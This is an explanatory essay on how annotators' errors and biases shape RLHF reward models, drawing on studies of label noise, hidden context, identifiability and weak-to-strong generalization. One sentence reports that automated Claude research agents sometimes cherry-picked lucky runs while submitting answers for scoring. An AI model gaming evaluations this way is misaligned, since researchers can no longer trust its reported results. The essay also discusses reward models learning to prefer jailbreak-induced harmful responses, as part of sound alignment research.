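Some inconsistency in people's reports does no lasting harm. Suppose many editors compare the two paragraphs about the drug trial, and each independently has a 70% chance of correctly picking the cautious one. A majority of eleven picks is wrong only 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never wrong. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem rests on simple assumptions of competence and independence, which here mean that each editor is more likely to be right than wrong and that one editor's mistake does not make another's more likely.

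If each editor has only a 30% chance of picking the cautious paragraph, a majority of eleven editors gets the order right just 8% of the time, and majorities of larger groups do worse. More data doesn't correct a fitted reward either when most picks favor the wrong paragraph. If 30 of 100 picks are for the cautious paragraph, its estimated lead is −0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 picks in the same proportion, the standard error falls to about 0.02, which makes the wrong order look more certain. If 70% of the picks are for the cautious paragraph, its estimated lead is 0.85, with the same standard errors.

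The mistakes in the second case are as independent as those in the first, so independence alone is not enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the competence condition explicit by assuming that annotators pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger. If they are accurate enough on most pairs, a model that closely reproduces their choices will put most responses in the right order. An editor who picks the confident paragraph 70% of the time breaks the assumption, so the result doesn't apply to her.

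Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the harmless case on a large scale. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, so they knew the "true" score of every response, and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true scores. The small models still got better at finding good responses as the number of comparisons grew. Progress was slow with or without the noise, and the gain followed roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% as that number goes from 600 to 300,000.

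Their proof also shows that nobody has to judge the same pair twice. If each pair among 500 responses is compared once, and each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins, then each score draws on 499 comparisons, and lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel. But Aouad and colleagues drew their noise from the Bradley-Terry formula, which always gives the better response more than even odds, so their experiment did not include an annotator who usually gets a pair wrong.

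### Errors that more data cannot remove

Errors can be correlated, or they can lean in one direction, and the effects are different. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with annotators whose judgement shifts under distressing working conditions. They offer the shift as a hypothesis, and their numbers are illustrative. If a fraction f of the judgements come from annotators in the shifted state, and that state raises the chance of choosing some response by δ, then

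observed rate = original rate + f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, people choose a response 53% of the time when they would otherwise have chosen it 50% of the time, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. The response's fitted reward is then about 0.12 higher than the alternative's, which is enough for fully optimised training with β at 0.1 to raise the response's share of the language model's answers from 50% to 77%.

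Correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one judgement each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. Their labels are about as informative as labels from 48 independent people. Hiring more groups would restore the precision, but the 3-point shift would remain if the same share of the new annotators worked in the shifted state.

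*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) is one of the few papers that directly compare random and systematic errors in ratings. It trained models to predict simulated human ratings from the scores of several LLM judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random errors of up to 3 points in 30% of the data, the predictions accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings. Systematic distortions did more damage, and the figure fell below 40% when they affected half the data. Because the two results come from different levels of corruption, they are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

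A reward can also learn systematic errors when annotators follow the standard in most comparisons. Suppose they follow it 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the overclaim reads well. Their overall rate is 70%, the same as in the harmless case, but a reward that fits both kinds of pair will score the overclaim higher on the remaining fifth.

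*CleanRM* (2026) criticises standard correction methods on similar grounds, because they generally assume one error rate for all comparisons. A uniform rate below one half would never reverse an order. *CleanRM* instead supplements the noisy labels with a few clean ones, which could help with the overclaims if someone can supply labels that follow the standard.

### How a fitted score averages over hidden context

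An editor who judges responses by their evidence on some days and by their readability on others produces a mixture of two rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to choices with this kind of hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being chosen over the others.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss. When the editor judged a single pair, the slope was P − 0.7, the predicted rate minus the observed one. If response a has several opponents, the slope with respect to its score adds up one such difference for each opponent c. At the minimum, the sum is zero:

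sum over c of [ predicted rate of a over c − observed rate of a over c ] = 0

The fit may therefore get every individual rate wrong, as long as the total number of wins it predicts for each response is right.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) complete the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Let f(t) be the average predicted chance that a response with score t beats a response drawn from the set, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because a higher score improves the predicted odds against every opponent. By the condition above, f(r(a)) equals a's average observed win rate, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

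The theorem applies to an ideal case with unlimited data, in which every pair is equally likely to come up and training reaches the minimum of the loss. If some responses come up more often as opponents, the average counts them more heavily. The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, whereas a real network computes all its scores with the same weights. When scores are independent, a response that every annotator prefers to another always scores higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the reward can contradict such a unanimous preference when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

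Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking responses by average win rate matches ranking them by the average value people place on them if hidden context adds independent random errors of the same kind to all the responses. An editor who is sometimes tired and misjudges every paragraph to the same degree would meet this condition, but not one who sometimes forgets about evidence, because her lapses always favour the overclaims.

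### How the careful paragraph loses

Suppose the editor now has three paragraphs to compare. A is careful, B overclaims fluently, and C overclaims clumsily. She has her rule about evidence in mind 55% of the time, and then she ranks them A, B, C. The other 45% of the time she goes by how confidently they read and ranks them B, C, A.

| Paragraph | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
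|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B, fluent overclaim | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1.52 |
| C, clumsy overclaim | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

The editor picks A over each of the others more often than not, yet the reward puts B first. The fitted scores imply that she picks B over A 63% of the time, but she actually does so 45% of the time. No set of scores could match all three rates. She always picks B over C, so B must score far above C, and if A scored higher than B, it would have to lead C by even more. But she picks A over C only 55% of the time, so the best fit is a compromise that puts A between B and C. Uneven attention led to a similar reversal in Xing's example, although the annotators there had only one standard.

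If the data contained only A and B, the reward would put A ahead by 0.20. Adding C reverses their order, even though the editor prefers B to C whatever she has in mind. Adding a fourth paragraph, D, which is careful but clumsy and always ranks just below A, changes the average win rates of A and B to 0.70 and 0.63 and puts A above B again. The reward's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other paragraphs are in the comparison set, even though the editor's judgement of the two has not changed.

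This is a problem for chatbots because a language model can produce many versions of the same answer. For A to come first, the editor must have her standard in mind more than two-thirds of the time if the set contains one clumsy overclaim, and more than 90% of the time if it contains eight. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives a condition of this type on how common one hidden context must be, for any finite number of contexts. Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy that reduces the effect of near-duplicates by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. However, someone has to decide how to measure closeness, and a measure based on subject matter might treat "lowers" and "lowered in these forty patients" as the same answer.

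Developers could also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, as Halpern and colleagues say many do. The reward then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In this example, A wins both of its votes and comes first. But the method needs several judgements of each pair, and it would put B first here if the standard were in mind less than half the time.

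Win rates also omit how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little time, but the others can lose their best chance of affording college. If each person makes only one comparison, a 50% win rate could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half feel strongly one way and half the other.

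### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect such conflicts. Instead of one score, the network gives each response a distribution of scores. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that people choose a over b is

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A second version assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores, which allows for other shapes. The spread does not stand for a shortage of data, and it can stay wide even with unlimited comparisons.

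A wide spread pulls a response's win rates towards 50% against both strong and weak opponents, which is the pattern A shows. If A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 20, and B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, the formula predicts that the editor picks A over B 54% of the time, A over C 56% of the time, and B over C almost always. These predictions are very close to her actual choices, and A's mean is above B's. The wide spread also shows that A is the paragraph on which her judgements conflict.

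To test the method on real comparisons, the researchers used Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. This caused little conflict at first, because the requests in the two halves differed so much that the criterion could be inferred from the request. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested each reward model on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

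| Criterion in the training data | Type of reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Matches people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Bell curve, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
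| Both | Ten fixed scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses only when responses were ranked by the first percentile of their distributions, which penalises any response that does badly under one of the criteria. In the best case, this ranking nearly halved the rate at which harmful responses were preferred under a single score, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. When responses were ranked by their means instead, both versions did worse than a single score.

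The method also detected the conflict in the dataset as a whole. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each one. In the bell-curve version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because mixed criteria produced 0.53 in one version and a single criterion produced it in the other, developers would need a comparable dataset to interpret that value.

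Later work supports using distributions to find disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models gave similar predictions whether annotators agreed or disagreed on a pair, and trained models with means and variances to distinguish the two kinds of pair. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows a distribution to have several peaks, and such distributions appeared more often where repeated human ratings disagreed more. Two peaks would describe the editor's rankings better than a bell curve, since she ranks A either first or last.

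But a wide spread or a second peak doesn't show which of her judgements is right. Ranking by the low end worked on the jailbreaks because the contested responses were the harmful ones, whereas the editor's contested paragraph is A, the careful one. In the distributions above, A's first percentile is about −44 and B's is about 0.8, so the same rule would rank B, the fluent overclaim, higher. The spread would be just as wide if her hedging were a bad habit and her liking for plain statements the better judgement. The relative size of two peaks would show how often she makes each judgement, but the more frequent one may be wrong.

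### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who had secretly swapped annotators' choices, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu trained reward models from two base models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, after reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Each reward model was then tested on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Accuracy was the share of these comparisons in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The margin was the average difference between the two scores, chosen minus rejected.

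The margin fell much faster than accuracy. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the drop in margin.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this difference. Swapping 10% of labels moves a choice rate of 70% to 66%, which cuts the lead from 0.85 to 0.66 but doesn't change the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. However, in a perfect fit, swapping 25% of labels would at least halve every lead, and Gemma's margin shrank less than that. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

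Accuracy can also stay steady while individual judgements change. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly changed because many of these differences corrected that version's mistakes. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information, but the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

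*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for random errors. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its model scored 0.804 when random labels replaced 25% of the originals, 0.757 at 50%, and 0.532 at 100%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Wu's because a random label is often correct by chance. Replacing half the labels at random has roughly the same effect as swapping a quarter of them.

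It also mattered which labels were wrong. In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest margins or on those with the smallest. Swapping the largest-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa ordered 23% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted version. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and raised that figure to 40%, close to the 44% when half of all labels were swapped at random.

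This is worrying because people are least consistent on close pairs, as the kidney studies found. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is a systematic error, whereas annotators who cannot decide would choose more nearly at random. The result is also surprising. One might expect reversed labels on clear pairs to do more harm, because they produce a larger loss and change the scores more. The test is worth repeating on larger models and other data before relying on the result.

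Wu tested how swapped labels affect a chatbot's answers by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. The uncorrupted reward model then scored the selected responses. Those it had selected itself beat a random response by 0.335 points on average, but those selected by the model trained with 50% of labels swapped were no better than random. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

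The uncorrupted model in these tests had learned from people's original choices, so the experiment measures departures from those reports, not from a standard. If the original labels favoured fluent answers that overclaimed, a reward model that resisted the label swaps would have kept that preference too.

Nobody knows how many of the original labels were already wrong. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time, and Wu infers an error rate of 10% to 15% from this. If researchers and annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would have been wrong about 25% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset. The estimates differ so much because the dataset records only what people chose, so each estimate relies on assumptions about the correct labels.

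## Whether choices alone can separate a standard from a bias

Interpreting the editor's picks requires a similar assumption, because two different explanations predict the same picks. When she picks the confident paragraph 70% of the time, she may value accuracy but give in to a confident tone, or she may value confident prose and recite her rule about evidence because editors are supposed to.

Her picks therefore do not identify her standard. Let s be the lead that the editor's standard gives the confident paragraph, and b the lead that her bias adds. Her choices fix only the sum:

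s + b = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

If her standard puts the confident paragraph 1 point behind, her bias is 1.85. If she really values confidence, her standard accounts for the whole 0.85 and her bias is zero. With ten thousand more picks, we could estimate the 0.85 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how to divide it between standard and bias. This holds for any number of responses, because any list of scores can serve as the standard if the bias makes up the difference.

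Researchers can use new pairs to answer easier questions, such as whether the editor goes by length or by evidence. They could also vary tone and evidence separately and measure how much each affects her picks. They would then know that tone matters to her, but not whether she would call its influence a mistake, since she might consider a confident tone part of good writing.

### Any behaviour fits any set of values

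Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what someone does. They describe a person by a reward R, which stands for what she wants, and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. All her biases belong to the planner. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, a pair of planner and reward fits when

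p(R) = π

To isolate the problem, they suppose that the learner already knows π completely. This is far more than any preference dataset contains.

Any reward fits a person's behaviour π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward. The practical risk is large, because whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, it falls short under some reward by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

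The next step considers an obvious remedy. Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. For the editor, they would be:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
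|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | She acts as she does regardless of what anything is worth |
| To do exactly what she does, since each of those actions is worth 1 and any other is worth 0 | She takes the action worth most at each moment |
| To avoid doing what she does, since each of those actions is worth −1 and any other is worth 0 | She takes the action worth least at each moment |

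These pairs are simple because anyone can build them from a pair that already fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any pair in the table. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest program that fits.

A similar construction reverses a person's values. Suppose the editor wants accuracy but falls short of it when the prose is confident. She makes the same choices as an editor who wants inaccuracy, acts against that goal, and has the same weakness for confident prose. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so preferring simpler descriptions barely helps to distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

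The last step is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair, the one most people would find reasonable, is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include facts about the size of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. But human behaviour is also complex, and the intended pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs would contain the intended one. Even so, simplicity would favour the intended pair by only a few lines of code, which is a weak basis for deciding what someone values.

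Ordinary reward fitting avoids the problem by assuming the Bradley-Terry model as the planner. In the editor's case, this amounts to setting b to zero, so the whole 0.85 counts as value. That is an assumption about error, though developers may not think of it as one.

### How people tell mistakes from values

People judge all the time whether someone's behaviour reflects what they want or a bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Because we assume that people underestimate how long work takes, we attribute the missed deadline to that bias rather than to a desire to lose sleep and be late.

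Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, and often agree with each other about it. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simpler explanations. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. But the agreement has limits, and they cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles.

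Their poker example shows how much the interpretation of a choice depends on such assumptions. Alice calls a bet with a strong hand, while Bob plays as though his is even stronger. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are exact opposites, but either could explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which goal she had, provided that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really was one. With a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting this behaviour also relies on assumptions about people.

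Developers can write these assumptions into a learner by hand, but only for biases that someone has thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, note that several methods for removing a reward model's bias toward length or flattery require developers to name the unwanted feature in advance. A language model's original training on text may supply other assumptions.

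Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the feature by splitting the network's internal description of a response into a part that determines the score and a part that should contain no information about people's choices. In one test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase was also scattered through the test data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on the main tests, while theirs lost 1.7. The result is useful, but the researchers knew the phrase was irrelevant because they had inserted it. If annotators had sincerely liked the phrase, they could have produced the same training data, and a model that ignored it would have been wrong about what they valued.

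If a learner knows someone's bias, the bias can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the learner can infer nothing about the rewards from her path. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger.

### Learning the bias and the reward together

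Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out the bias itself. They simulated agents moving around small grids where a few squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. They trained a neural network to infer both how the agents planned and which rewards they were pursuing. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward someone would collect by acting on what the network learned.

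| What the learner had to go on | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The true rewards in 7,000 grids, before inferring them in 1,000 others | 89.5% |
| An initial assumption that the agent plans well, which it could then revise | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption that the agent plans well but with random error | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption that the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way in every grid | 2.6% |

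The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that, without a starting assumption, the learner cannot distinguish an agent that seeks rewards from one that seeks the opposite. The other rows show that an approximate assumption can be enough, and that learners did better on average when they could revise it. But when the agent planned perfectly, an exact model of its planning recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while a network that had learned to plan from the 7,000 known grids recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the planner, and that learners would need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Planning networks may have improved since 2019, but a better network would still need one of the assumptions.

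The assumption in the second row does not suit the editor. A learner that starts by supposing she is nearly right will take her 70% at face value. Known answers are more promising. Suppose she compares paragraphs whose claims are equally well supported, one in a confident tone and one in a hesitant tone, and picks the confident one 78% of the time. The log-odds are then about 1.27, which is the effect of tone alone. If tone has the same effect on the two paragraphs about the drug trial, then

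s = 0.85 − 1.27 = −0.42

The corrected score ranks the cautious paragraph higher, even though she picks it only 30% of the time. This qualifies the negative argument's third premise, that nothing in the fitting corrects a systematic departure. Fitting can correct one if someone supplies cases with known right answers.

The correction assumes that tone affects the editor equally in both kinds of comparison. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption very strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. The correction also assumes that tone should not count when the evidence is equal. Someone who thinks confident prose is better prose would say that the 1.27 is part of the standard, and the editor's picks could not prove them wrong.

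The problem would remain even if people gained experience and stopped making mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches someone learn what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, it can find an option that is nearly best for her, but not how much she values the others. A viewer who always picks thrillers may like nothing else, or may like everything equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could recover all her values only by assuming a particular formula for her errors, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. RLHF uses how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, as well as which one she prefers, so even an editor who no longer made mistakes would leave part of her standard unidentified.

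### Biased and unbiased users who act alike

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system can at least detect that a user is biased. They use a bandit model, in which a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success. After each result, she updates her beliefs about the option she tried. To make the next choice, she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her beliefs and chooses the option with the highest rate.

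Now suppose that a fixed distortion affects what she perceives. She recognises a success as a success 75% of the time, and mistakes a failure for a success 15% of the time. An option that really succeeds 60% of the time will then seem to succeed 51% of the time:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51

In one of the paper's examples, four options have true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35%, but the biased user perceives rates of 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. A second user is unbiased, and her options have true success rates equal to those the first user perceives. If both start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to perceive a success at every step, so their beliefs and choices follow the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than chance at telling the two users apart, however long it watches. In simulations of up to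 800 choices, standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time.

The distortion in this example leaves the options in the right order, but other distortions do not. If the user recognises successes only 30% of the time and mistakes failures for successes 80% of the time, the worst option looks best to her, and an observer who trusted her choices would infer the reverse of her preferences.

In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true results could tell the users apart. Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer who can change the results without seeing them can expose confirmation bias. They model this bias as a tendency to misread failures that grows as the user becomes surer of an option. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias misreads the failures and keeps choosing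 it. In one simulation, the two users' next choices differed sharply after 16 forced failures in a row.

The same test can fail to detect a fixed distortion. A user who sometimes misses successes but always recognises failures perceives the forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does, so the two still act alike. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify other fixed distortions, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

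These results come from a mathematical model and simulations of it, not from a study of annotators. Annotators do not usually see a payoff after each click, and their biases may change with the task. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and they think nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. But the reason their test sometimes fails also applies to annotation. An intervention is informative only if the competing explanations predict different responses to it. Showing the editor more confident paragraphs would not help, because we would expect her to pick them whether she valued confidence or merely gave in to it.

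### Evidence that could break the tie

The two explanations of the editor's picks do predict different behaviour after she chooses. If she then edits the winning paragraph and changes "proves" to "suggests", the edit is hard to explain by a love of confident prose. A learner that treats the edit as evidence of her standard assumes that her corrections reveal more than her choices. That assumption is plausible if she has time to work on each sentence, but less so if she is only applying a house style she privately dislikes.

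She may also take back her pick when a colleague points out the overclaim. The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate and considers extending this assumption to other things they say about their values, but warns that people sometimes lie or mislead. Retractions can also depend on which argument people heard last. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one answer to the puzzle about gambles. Participants might have retracted different choices if the researchers had argued for the other answer.

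Developers could instead ask the annotator to judge again under better conditions, with the trial report at hand and ten minutes to read it. This assumes that the new conditions remove errors without adding any. An annotator with ten minutes to fill may start to penalise faults that no reader would mind. And if the developers choose the conditions that produce the answers they expect, they replace her standard with their own.

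A stated rule avoids some of these difficulties, because the editor can write it before she sees any paragraph that might sway her. But treating the rule as authoritative assumes she would stand by it in cases she did not foresee. For example, she might want an exception for headlines, which have no room for "in these forty patients".

All this evidence is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. An editor who values confidence but defers to colleagues would also withdraw her choice. But the learner can now assume that an editor means it when she rereads a sentence and withdraws her choice, which is easier to believe than that her first click was right. Researchers can also test for deference by having the colleague make a false criticism.

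These kinds of evidence can also conflict. Suppose the editor reads the trial report, takes her ten minutes, repeats her rule and still picks the confident paragraph. If her considered judgement has authority, the rule has an exception she never stated, perhaps for readers who would find the cautious version confusing. If the rule has authority, she has repeated her mistake despite taking more time.

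## What trained reward models have picked up

The editor's picks are consistent with more than one rule, but a reward model trained on them might still learn hers. If the language model it starts from already represents the rule, because its training text included many objections to overclaiming, a few labels might be enough to get the reward model to use it. The reward model could then apply the rule more consistently than the editor does, because it always gives the same text the same score.

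### Learning more than the labels contain

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this idea at OpenAI, with small language models in place of fallible people. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how far it improved on its teacher:

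gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks. Training only pushed GPT-4 to match those labels, so the improvement had to come from what it had learned before. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they disagreed with the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%.

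Reward modelling went much worse. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels in this test were also human choices, taken from the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, so a student that recovered the whole gap would only have predicted people's choices as well as a model trained on them directly.

Students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should reproduce the teacher exactly, including its errors. However, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a smaller model's mistakes are hard for pretrained models to imitate. Human mistakes could be easier to imitate, since language models learn so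 much about human behaviour from text, and a preference for confident prose seems especially easy to pick up.

By 2026 the 10% no longer looked like a fixed limit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the problem using small open models. On chat preferences, two researchers had spent a week tuning older methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, though they could submit answers for scoring without limit and sometimes cherry-picked lucky runs. One of their methods, which recovered 78%, uses the teacher's confidence and the strong model's initial preference to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then corrects the labels. When the team tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. The model's own preferences, at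 least as measured by a one-token answer, were too weak to correct the labels.

### Doing without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no human labels at all. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. It looks for a high value of

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

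where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be a pair of labels that put A above B and B above A. The first part favours labels that all seem to follow a single concept, and the second rules out trivial solutions such as calling everything true.

Llama 3 models trained on these labels judged factual claims and mathematical solutions about as well as models trained on the right answers. Asking the pretrained models directly often worked no better than guessing. The factual claims came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the models seem to represent a difference between what is true and what people tend to believe. For comparing the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers, training on these labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

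That last result nearly supports the positive case, but the test answers were the majority verdicts of four people, whereas each training label came from one person. The method may therefore have done better only by avoiding random errors, and if all four people liked confident prose, a model could score well by favouring it too. Because the method also discarded the human labels, the result shows that a pretrained model can represent a standard, but not that a reward fitted to people's choices would express it.

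The model must also associate the standard with the task. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Overclaiming should be easier to find because it is a familiar complaint, but an editor's peculiar house rule might be as hard to find as the preference for the sun.

### What comes with the base model

A reward model may also keep unwanted biases from its earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than models built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual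 goals, such as "freedom" and "success". On average, the top ten answers of a Gemma-based model included five words about relationships and none about individual goals, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model.

The researchers then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The difference narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers traced the difference to the base models, which had assigned different probabilities to the two kinds of word before any reward training. Overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen.

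One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a mistake. But the experiment counts against the last step of the negative argument, that the reward expresses the reports. The two models learned from identical reports and scored answers differently, so their rewards also expressed something else, though not necessarily a standard. If the editor's picks fit both her rule and a preference for confidence, a Llama-based reward model might learn one and a Gemma-based model the other.

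### What people's choices favour

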